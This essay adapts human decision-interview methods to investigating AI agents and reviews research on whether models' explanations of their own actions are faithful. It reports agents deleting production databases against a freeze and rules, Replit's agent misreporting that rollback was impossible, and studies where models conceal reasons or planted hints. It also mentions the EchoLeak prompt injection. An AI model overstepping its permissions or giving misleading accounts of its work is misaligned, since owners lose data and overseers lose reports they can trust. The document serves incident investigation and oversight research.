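# Post-hoc structured interviews as evidence about the reasoning of AI agents and their supervisors

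## What a structured retrospective interview is and what it can recover

In a structured retrospective interview, an interviewer asks someone a fixed set of questions about each key decision they made during a past event. Psychologists developed the method to learn how firefighters and other experts decide under pressure. An investigator can ask the same questions of an AI agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line or a database. The investigator can also question the agent's supervisor, the person or AI system that assigns, watches, approves or corrects its work. The answers are self-reports, which are statements an agent or person makes about its own actions, reasons or states, and it is unsettled how reliable they are. Nobody appears to have validated the whole interview on AI agents, so the evidence comes mostly from tests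 of single questions and from a long debate about whether people's self-reports are reliable.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds says AI coding tool*, when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent first answered that the database now appeared empty and that something had cleared the data since his last login. When he asked outright whether it had deleted the database without permission, it answered yes.

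The agent also told Lemkin that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work, although it did. According to Lemkin's posts of 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, the agent said the rollback would fail because it had destroyed all versions of the database.

Some of these answers are easier to check than others. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database. He could also have checked the claim about rollback, since The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described the feature as covering database changes. The claim of panic is harder to check because no entry in a database log corresponds to panic. "I panicked" is also what a person would write when apologising for such an accident. Lemkin told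 Fortune that he would now challenge what such an agent told him. That is sensible, but a challenge requires something to check the answer against, and he had no such evidence about the panic.

### The Critical Decision Method

The best-developed interview of this kind is the Critical Decision Method, which takes a person back through a real incident, decision by decision. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a project on fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical Decision Method*, a short account on Klein's website, dates it to 1988, but the fireground studies began earlier. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) cites results from 1985. The interview is loosely based on John Flanagan's critical incident technique of 1954. The researchers could not ask commanders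 to think aloud on the job, because unusual fires cannot be scheduled and few commanders would agree to narrate one while fighting it.

*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes an interview in which the interviewer goes over the same incident in four passes, or "sweeps". First, the interviewee must choose an incident in which they made the decisions and those decisions affected the outcome, and recount it from start to finish without interruption. Second, the interviewer tells the story back, invites corrections, and builds a timeline with the interviewee. In a study of 31 emergency responders, for example, the interviewer asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name its key scenes. Third, the interviewer stops at each turning point and asks prepared questions about it. Fourth, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions. Hospital consultants who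 had described a difficult referral to intensive care, for instance, had to say what a novice would have done, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what they would advise a colleague.

In *Supporting Domain Characterization in Visualization Design Studies With the Critical Decision Method*, Cibulski, Dimara and colleagues instead divide the procedure into five stages, because they treat the search for decision points as separate from the timeline. They expect an interview to last about two hours, and they repeat Klein's advice to use two interviewers and record the session.

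The uninterrupted story comes first so that the interviewee's own emphasis comes through before the interviewer's categories can shape it. Klein and MacGregor wanted the interviewer to be a listener "rather than an interrogator". The timeline establishes what information the person had at each moment, which helps the interviewer avoid crediting a commander with knowledge that arrived ten minutes later. Going back over the events from more than one angle also revives memory, a technique that had already helped eyewitnesses give accurate testimony.

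The rest of the interview depends on the decision points. Klein and MacGregor define a decision point as a moment when the person could have taken another course of action. One of their commanders had to rescue an unconscious woman from a highway overpass. He first considered the usual harness, saw that it would not work, rejected a second standard piece of equipment, and chose a ladder belt after picturing how the rescue would go. For an AI agent, the definition should also require that a different action by the agent or its supervisor would have had consequences. A long run contains hundreds of steps, and most of them, such as listing a directory or opening a file, do not commit either of them to anything.

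In an invented case, a company tells a coding agent to free disk space on a server. The agent reads an outdated note saying that a backup folder is no longer in use. It asks its supervisor for approval, gets it, and deletes the folder at step 41. Klein and MacGregor's list of questions for wildfire commanders has eleven items, from time pressure to the mistakes a novice might make. Four of them cover most of what an investigator would want to know about step 41.

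| Subject | What Klein and MacGregor asked about the commander | What an investigator could ask the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What was the command objective? | What were you trying to achieve at step 41? |
| Information | What relevant information did the officer have, and how did he get it? | What did you know about the folder, and where did you learn it? |
| Rejected options | Which other options did the officer consider? | What else could you have done, and did you consider it then? |
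| Confidence | How confident was the officer in the information? | How sure were you that the note was right, and that deletion was safe? |

The original confidence question covered only the information, and this version also covers the choice itself. The question about goals has to refer to a specific moment, because goals change. A commander who arrives to put out a fire may realise that it is too far advanced and switch to getting the residents out.

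Such interviews can sometimes recover a good deal from people. Klein and MacGregor describe a study of paramedics that listed the cues they used to recognise heart attack victims, in some cases before the standard symptoms appeared. The list became the basis of a training videotape. A meta-analysis of 20 studies, which Brown and colleagues cite, found that training built on interviews of this kind produced large gains (Hedges' g = 0.871, or almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation for the average trainee). The accounts therefore contain real knowledge about how to do the job, but this doesn't show that any one expert's account of any one decision is correct. A paramedic who knows which cues matter in general could still be wrong about which ones she used in a particular case.

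Klein and MacGregor, who developed the method, found that cues were especially hard to elicit when a commander had recognised a situation as typical and acted, and easier when there had been time to deliberate. They also report that experts rarely describe weighing more than one option. Even the commander on the overpass considered his options one at a time and never compared them. For many decision points, the true answer to "what did you reject?" is therefore "nothing", but an interviewee who senses that the interviewer wants a list may make one up.

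There is less evidence about the method's reliability than about its usefulness. Klein and MacGregor thought that memory for these incidents "appears quite good", even after a year or more, because the incidents were vivid and people had thought and talked about them since. But retelling can also change a memory to make a better story. Klein and MacGregor checked their notes and timelines against tapes of the interviews, which catches the interviewer's mistakes but not the interviewee's. In a 1987 technical report, Taynor, Crandall and Wiggins examined the method's reliability by looking at how far separate coders agree when they analyse the same material. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that the interviewee's account is true.

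The interview's purpose also matters. Brown and colleagues hold that the interviewer's job is to understand how an expert reached a choice, never to judge whether it was valid. Someone investigating a deleted backup folder does have to judge, and the people and systems being questioned may have something to lose.

### Do people know why they acted?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the sceptical case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one demonstration, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

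Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation rely on a shared theory about what normally makes someone prefer one thing to another, and do not look inward at all. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows from the same year supports this. Participants rated a job applicant whose file varied in five respects, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They then reported how much each fact had influenced their ratings. A second group, who had never seen the file, guessed how much such facts would influence a person. The reports and the guesses agreed closely. Except on ratings of the applicant's intelligence, neither matched the influence that the experimenters had measured, so making the judgement had given participants almost no advantage in explaining it.

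Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experiments of this design are unfair to the participants. Each person read only one version of the file, so they could not see how a different version would have affected their rating. The experimenters knew only because they could compare groups. The objection is a good one, but it also applies to retrospective interviews. If making a decision once does not reveal its causes to the person making it, an interviewer should not expect to hear them.

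K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more constructive answer in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that a report's reliability depends on what it draws on. People can soundly report what they were attending to if it is still in short-term memory, which means speaking during the task or immediately afterwards. Reports get worse with delay. They also get worse when the question concerns something the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer an answer, and an inference can sound exactly like a memory. On this account, the shoppers could have reliably said which pair they had handled last, but could only have inferred why they preferred it, because the cause had never been in their minds.

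We can use this to grade the four questions. "What information did you have?" is better than "What made you decide?" because it comes close to asking what the person attended to, while the second mostly asks for an inference. Interviewers using the Critical Decision Method tend to ask the better kind of question, but usually weeks or months after the event.

A later experiment strengthened the case for scepticism. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had *not* picked, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and in no more than 26% when every kind of later suspicion was counted. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had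 not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. They also compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found hardly any difference in emotion, specificity or certainty. This may be the most uncomfortable finding for an interviewer, because specific and confident accounts tend to persuade people.

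When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, however, a trained interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had made some of their choices. With that help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. By the same team's count, people in the original experiment had missed it in 79.6% of cases. How people are questioned can therefore greatly affect what they recover, and Klein's method rests on the same assumption.

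Detecting a swap requires a good memory of which face one picked, and a long guided description might well strengthen that memory without giving anyone access to what caused the preference. Nobody gave the shoppers in the stockings study a guided interview, and it is far from obvious that one would have led them to say "because it was on the right". The human evidence supports careful questioning about what people saw, did and considered, but it gives much weaker support to their accounts of what caused their choices.

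### What changes when the interviewee is a language model

A language model generates text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. For an agent, that text is the transcript of its run, which contains the instructions, the agent's own messages, its tool calls and their results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long task the surrounding software may drop the oldest part of the transcript or replace it with a summary. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. This trace resembles the think-aloud commentary that Klein could not get from his commanders. Some systems remove it from the transcript afterwards. The surrounding software also keeps a separate action log of tool calls and results, which the agent does not write.

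A fire commander remembers an incident afterwards. An agent ordinarily does not, because its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, stay fixed while it works. It can recall the incident only from text in its context window, including any notes it saved to a file and reads back. If step 41 is still in the context window, the agent can reproduce the outdated note word for word a year later, which no commander can do. But it has no record of the deletion once step 41 is gone, and it may answer questions about it just as fluently.

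An agent's answer about its own conduct can therefore come from three sources, and they are worth very different amounts.

Some answers come from rereading the transcript, such as "I read a note saying the folder was no longer in use, and my supervisor approved the deletion." Such an answer may be true and may save an investigator hours of searching through a long run, but anyone else with the transcript, including another model, could have given it.

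*General knowledge of why agents do such things.* Models train on vast amounts of human writing, including many apologies, confessions and engineers' reports on their own accidents. A model can use that material to produce a plausible explanation even when there is nothing to explain. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologized, though no such conversation had taken place. Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers also drew on general knowledge to explain themselves, although the shoppers had actually made the choices they were explaining.

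*Access to the internal process.* Here the answer would draw on the computation that produced the deletion. This could happen in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, because the model generates each new piece of text using numerical states from earlier positions as well as the words themselves. If the same model answers with the same transcript in place, some of the states behind step 41 are still available to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them when it describes itself. A different model reading that transcript computes its own states, and a model given only a summary of the run has no states from step 41 to use.

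Only internal access adds information that an outside reader lacks. When people ask an agent why it did something, they tend to assume its answer comes from this source.

A more recent deletion shows how a single answer can mix the sources. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and its backups in one call to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, questioned the agent and published its answers. Landymore quotes them in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* and warns that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it depends heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

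Some of what the agent wrote seems to come from rereading the record. It said it had run a destructive action that nobody requested and had not read the provider's documentation, and a transcript would settle both points. Its statement that it "violated every principle" compares its conduct with the safety rules that, Crane says, the company had written into the project's configuration, so the agent needed only the rules and the record to make it. But the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment is about what it believed when it acted. That claim could reflect internal access, restate something in a reasoning trace, or be the explanation any competent engineer would offer after seeing the damage, since such accidents usually happen through a mistaken guess about scope. We can't tell which from the wording of the confession.

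Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually caused the behaviour, rather than just sounding plausible. An answer can be accurate on every point in the transcript and still be unfaithful if it leaves out the deciding factor. A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that another model could not learn from the same transcripts and data. To show this, a researcher has to compare the model's answers with an outsider's, much as Nisbett and Bellows did with people.

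Suppose the agent in the invented case says it would have deleted the folder even without the supervisor's approval. The transcript shows the approval and the deletion, but not whether one led to the other. The inquiry would probably stop there if the interviewee were human, but with an agent, an investigator can take the approval out of the transcript, run the model again from the same point, and see whether it still deletes the folder.

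## Setting up the interview: what to preserve, whom to ask and how to word it

An investigator can rerun the model from step 41 only if the company still has everything the model received at that step. The same records determine who can answer questions about the deletion and what information they can base their answers on.

In the invented case, the server's disk is 94% full. An engineer tells the agent to free 200 gigabytes and stays on as its supervisor. At step 12 the agent reads the note about the backup folder, which is fourteen months old. At step 23 it lists the folder's contents, and the newest files date from the previous night. At step 38 it asks for approval to delete the folder. It describes the folder as unused and doesn't mention the age of the note or the dates of the files. The engineer approves 40 seconds later, at step 39. At step 41 the agent deletes the folder, which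 held the company's only recent backups. It continues with other clean-up work until step 90, and nobody notices the loss until the next morning. The agent's decision points are steps 38 and 41, and the engineer's is step 39.

### What to save

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the methods of accident investigators in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

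- System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its standing instructions (the system prompt), and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague task, excessive access or bad information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues mean flaws that show in the agent's output, and they do not assume that it has a human-like mind.

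In the backup case, the outdated note is a contextual factor, and scaffolding that lets a clean-up agent delete backups is a system factor. If the agent overlooked the dates at step 23, it made an error of observation. If it noticed them and still treated the note as current, it made an error of understanding. An interview is most likely to help with questions like which of these two errors occurred, but it can't reveal much about training, because an agent has no record of its own training.

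For each decision point, an investigator needs:

- the exact versions of the model, the scaffolding and the tools
- the model's full input, including the system prompt, messages and tool results, in their original order
- the reasoning trace, including any encrypted copy
- the state of whatever the agent acted on, before and after (here, the contents of the folder)
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each piece of text

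The records that Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep include all of these in some form. Their list does not include questioning the agent, but an interview depends on most of the same material. They regard reasoning traces as useful for finding causes in all three groups. Their example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker's email make the assistant reveal private data, shows why. From the public record, they could not tell whether the assistant mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

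Such records can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the provider stored nothing. A company that lets an agent delete things should keep its own copies of these records.

Even complete records don't guarantee an exact rerun. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation on how Claude models reason, recent models accept only the default temperature. An investigator therefore cannot lower the temperature to reduce randomness, and has to run many copies instead.

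### Whom to ask

The obvious choice is to interview the original session by typing a question where the run left off, much as Lemkin did with Replit's agent. By step 90, the session may have lost much of the information it needs to answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction, the automatic summarising of earlier parts of the conversation, for long runs. Developers can also clear old tool results. If the software compacted the first 50 steps of the backup run at step 70, the agent would answer from a summary that might include the note but not its age. The session also contains everything that happened after the deletion, and each answer is added to the context for the next.

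The investigator would do better to interview a copy restarted from a point saved just after step 41. Its context still contains the note, the file dates and the approval, but not the outcome, whereas she could only ask a person to set hindsight aside. She can also start any number of copies and ask each a different question.

If there is no saved point, the interviewer can open a new conversation with the same model and paste in the transcript. The model is then reading about the run, and how she introduces the transcript may affect what it says. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models tested gave higher ratings when a label named them as the author than when it named another model. These models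 were rating texts rather than explaining decisions, but it would still be sensible to leave the transcript unattributed, or to present it once as the model's own and once as another model's and compare the answers.

The remaining respondent is a different model given the same transcript. Its answers are the baseline for judging whether the agent has privileged access to its own reasoning. If both give the same explanation, the agent's adds nothing to what another model could infer from the transcript.

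The results in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) are a good reason to insist on this baseline. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour on nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only r = 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28), and averaging other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). When given a model's past results, a separate analyst model also predicted that model's behaviour better (0.28) than the model itself did from the same results (0.19).

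These were predictions, and an agent could know more about a decision it has just made than about what it would do in general. But an investigator shouldn't assume that it does.

### When the reasoning is missing

Many interfaces hide a model's reasoning from its users, and some also hide it from the model on later turns. A turn begins with a user's message and ends when the model finishes its reply, so a single turn can include dozens of tool calls.

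Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Users get a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, no readable text. The user's software receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request. Most newer Claude models can then read the reasoning from all earlier turns. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5, can read only the reasoning from the current turn. The interviewer's first question starts a new turn, which removes the reasoning behind the deletion from the context of these older models.

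OpenAI's documentation describes a similar change. By default, GPT-5.6 models can see reasoning from earlier turns, unlike models released before them. Each response has a field that records which rule applied, and an investigator should save that field. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss, another OpenAI model, and read its raw reasoning. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop that reasoning from the context once the model has given a final answer.

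An agent that no longer has access to its earlier reasoning has to infer why it acted from its actions and their results, as any other reader would. If it then says "I considered compressing the logs first", it may only be guessing at what a careful agent would have considered.

How much it matters to lose earlier reasoning seems to depend on the model. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multi-turn tasks, deleting the reasoning from earlier turns as they worked but keeping the actions and results. The change in success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Some models evidently rely heavily on their earlier reasoning, but nobody appears to have tested whether deleting it makes their accounts of past decisions worse.

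The encryption also makes restarted copies harder to use. On Anthropic's newest models, stored reasoning is valid only if everything before it is unchanged. If an investigator removes the engineer's approval from the transcript, the interface may reject the request because the reasoning that followed no longer matches. Reasoning from some models works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, which could prevent an outside investigator from using it.

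Many other models cannot read the encrypted reasoning. If one of them serves as the baseline, the agent may give a better explanation simply because it had more to read, which would not show privileged access. A fair comparison gives both models the same readable material, even if that includes only a summary of the reasoning.

### How to word the questions

Roe (2024), in *Local rationality questions*, provides a table of questions, many based on Klein's work, for investigators who interview healthcare staff. The aim is to find out why a decision made sense to the person at the time. The table starts with an open request to describe what was happening, and questions about goals, information and options come later. Roe also advises investigators not to use the word "mistake" with staff.

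Starting with an open-ended question matters at least as much with a language model. An interviewer who begins with "Why did you ignore the file dates?" reveals that the dates were important and that they think the agent ignored them. The agent's later answers about what it knew may then include the dates, whether or not they played any part at step 41. No published experiment appears to have tested how the order of questions affects an agent's answers. With restarted copies, though, the interviewer can ask each question of a copy that has answered no others.

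There is much more evidence about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, took questions about images that five models had answered correctly and suggested a wrong answer to the models in five ways. A flat assertion worked best. When it came with the question, the models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for a claim of authority, 40% for an appeal to what other people think and about 24% for an expression of strong conviction. An interviewer can therefore sway a model's answer without sounding forceful, and even a passing remark such as "The note misled you" may be enough.

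Recording the agent's own answer before applying pressure does not always help. When Islam and colleagues applied pressure after the model had answered, Grok 4.2's average rate of giving in fell from 37% to 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%. The models' reasoning shifted along with their answers, so a long explanation does not prove that the agent resisted the suggestion. Islam and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues in which seventeen models conformed more and more as the pressure continued.

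Even a neutral-sounding challenge can change an answer. In earlier studies reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. The same paper cautions that a model that keeps its answer may still be strongly influenced by the user's opinion, because the answer changes only when that influence outweighs how firmly the model held it.

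*SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and first-person framing increased the effect. It also cites a 2025 study in which rebuttals that quoted a source were the most effective at changing a model's answer. An investigator who wants to confront the agent with an extract from the log should therefore wait until she has recorded what the agent says without it.

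None of these experiments asked an agent about something it had done during a long task. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) comes closer. Four models worked on a task that was secretly impossible, and with every tool call they rated the unpleasantness of their current state from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring equilibrium, but it did nothing. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops. In two of the four models, the effect remained even when they were told to ignore such language and report only on the task. The models gave these ratings during the task, not afterwards, but the result suggests that an instruction to stick to the facts is weak protection against loaded wording.

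The word "you" also affects the answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. An interviewer can ask some copies what "you" did and others what "the agent" did, and check whether the second group judges the actions more harshly.

Anthropic warns that some Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning. "What information did you use?" is less likely to be refused than "Show me your chain of thought". It is also a better question, for the reasons Ericsson and Simon gave about people.

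### What agreement between copies shows

Suppose the investigator asks 20 restarted copies why they deleted the folder, and 19 cite the note. She has learned that the answer is stable across samples. If the copies had split evenly between the note and the engineer's approval, she would have had little reason to trust any one copy's answer.

But a stable answer can still be false. The copies have the same weights and the same transcript, so they are likely to share the same errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate witnesses. Blandfort and Pawar found that their models' predictions were consistent but poor. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any of the school and university subjects tested, but its measured rate varied from subject to subject.

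Agreement between copies is somewhat more informative if the wording varies between them, because an explanation that recurs across several neutral phrasings is at least not a product of one of them. Phrasing did matter when Islam and colleagues reworded their pressure messages, though the differences between phrasings of the same kind of pressure were only about half as large as the differences between kinds.

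### Ten questions for the backup case

The schedule below adapts Roe's table to the deletion at step 41. The question about confidence comes from Klein and MacGregor, because Roe's table does not have one.

| | Question for the agent | What the original asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe what happened from the start of the task up to step 41. | What was happening at the time |
| 2 | If another agent had taken over just before step 41, what would you have told it about the folder? | How they would have described the situation to a colleague |
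| 3 | What was your aim at step 41? | What their goal was, leaving the outcome aside |
| 4 | What information about the folder did you use, and where did you get it? | What information they used and how they obtained it |
| 5 | Did you consider other ways to free the space, or did this look like a routine case? | Which options they considered, or whether it was a standard scenario |
| 6 | What instructions or rules applied to deleting files on this server? | Which guidelines or policies applied |
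| 7 | What did you tell your supervisor about the folder, and what did you take the reply to mean? | How the team communicated |
| 8 | What did you expect to happen after the deletion? | What they expected to happen |
| 9 | How sure were you, from 0 to 100%, that nobody needed the folder? | How confident they were in their information |
| 10 | What information might have led you to do something else? | What training, knowledge or information might have helped |

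Question 5 keeps Roe's alternative of a standard scenario, which lets an agent say so if it considered nothing else. Question 7 omits the age of the note and the file dates because the investigator wants to see whether the agent brings them up.

Every copy should answer question 1 first. Then some copies can go through the rest of the list in order, while others answer only one more question each. Comparing the two groups shows whether earlier answers are shaping later ones. The outside model should get the same questions, with "the agent" in place of "you".

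The interviewer should only then tell some of the copies what the folder contained and ask them questions 4 and 9 again. She should also ask other copies both questions again without telling them what it contained, because being asked twice can be enough to change an answer.

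## Asking what information drove the decision

In question 4 of the schedule, the interviewer asks the agent what information about the folder it used and where it got that information. The agent can answer part of this by rereading the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show which of the many things the agent read led it to delete the folder. To find out how well models can identify what led to a decision, researchers create cases in which they already know the cause.

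### The planted-cue test

A counterfactual test changes one thing in a model's input and reruns the model to see whether its behaviour changes. For example, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, she has evidence that the cue changed its answer. Models' answers vary by chance, so a careful researcher runs both versions many times. She then checks whether the model names the cue when it explains its answer. The disclosure rate is the share of cases in which a model, when asked, names an influence known to have changed its behaviour.

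The stockings experiment had the same logic, but Nisbett and Wilson could not have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first choice, which is easy to do with a language model.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt could sway models' answers without being mentioned in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in prompts and found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

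Like most work in this area, those two studies examined what models wrote while answering. Neither involved interviewing the models afterwards.

### Reasons inserted into the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what information drove their decisions. They planted the cue in the model's own reasoning trace, so the experiment also tests whether a model will report reasoning it has just followed.

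They used requests that models nearly always answer with at least one predictable item, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They then inserted a first-person reason for leaving that item out and let the model continue. Some reasons were extreme, such as that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. Others were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

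Hao and colleagues tested 50 requests on three models whose reasoning is open to inspection: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. For each request, they sampled 100 answers per model with no insertion, 100 with an extreme reason inserted and 100 with a plausible one, for a total of 45,000 answers. Without an insertion, every model named the expected item more than 99% of the time, so when an answer left the item out after an insertion, the insertion was almost certainly the cause.

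The researchers followed up on the 30,000 answers that had an inserted reason by asking the model questions such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave essentially the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Another model sorted the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

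| Model | Inserted reason | Answers that still named the item | Disclosure rate as published | Highest possible rate among changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
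| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% | 16.5% |

The last column corrects for an inconsistency in the paper. According to the paper's description of the method, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, but the description of the experiment and the total of 30,000 imply that they asked it every time. If they did, some models had to explain why they had omitted Einstein from a list that included him, and they had no influence to disclose. Dividing the published rate by the share of answers that had changed gives the highest possible true rate. The correction makes little difference to most of the table, but it could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from about a third to more than three-fifths.

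It also matters whether the inserted text was still in the model's context when the question came, since a model can hardly be blamed for not giving a reason it can no longer read. Hao and colleagues do not say how they handled this in the main runs. The text was still there in the two full transcripts they print, and one of the replies they counted as disclosure refers to an emotional instruction in the model's private "think" section. Missing text therefore probably doesn't explain the low rates, though the paper doesn't establish this for all three models.

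When the models did not disclose the reason, they usually gave a different one. Some said they had wanted a range of fields, or that Einstein's main work came too early in the century. In one of the two printed transcripts, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before its reply mentions the hateful motive and continues, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." In the other, the reasoning never mentions the motive and treats the omission as a deliberate provocation. Hao and colleagues regard the general pattern as concealment, partly because of an analysis of Qwen3-8B's internal activations.

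The first transcript looks like concealment, but the set-up may have encouraged it. The system prompt in both transcripts stated that the model's think section was private and that the user could not see it without permission. An investigator should check whether the agent's own instructions contain anything similar before drawing strong conclusions from its silence.

For an interviewer, the most useful result is that every model disclosed plausible reasons far more often than extreme ones, although both had entered its reasoning in the same way. A model's willingness to give a reason seems to depend on how the reason sounds. In the backup case, the agent will probably be quick to say "I relied on a note that turned out to be old", because that is a respectable explanation. It might be less willing to say that it had seen the recent file dates and gone ahead because the disk was nearly full.

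### Leaving an influence out and denying it

An agent that leaves the note out of its final report has not done the same thing as an agent that denies, when asked, that the note affected its decision. Much of the evidence people cite for dishonest explanations concerns only omissions from what agents volunteer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives the largest count of it. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the hinted option over the correct one. For these cases, he searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

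| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that appeared in the trace. The share of cases where models acknowledged the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Acknowledgment also varied with the type of hint. When a professor's opinion had swayed the models, they acknowledged it in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint came from a stolen answer key or a similarly improper source, they acknowledged it only in the trace 62.7% of the time.

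These numbers are weaker evidence of concealment than they look. In the models with the highest omission rates, most omissions were bare answers such as "C", which omit all reasoning. Keyword matching is also crude, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons. But some cases are harder to explain this way. When asked about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that the medical facts favoured one option but chose the hinted one instead. Its answer supported that choice with a physiological mechanism that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

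Unlike that study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) questioned its models. Mehta planted hints towards wrong answers in questions for 11 models. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta then asked them whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning, and urged them to answer honestly. They confirmed noticing hints in 99.4% of the trials. GPT-5.2 had mentioned hints 2.0% of the time, but when asked, it confirmed noticing them 99.5% of the time.

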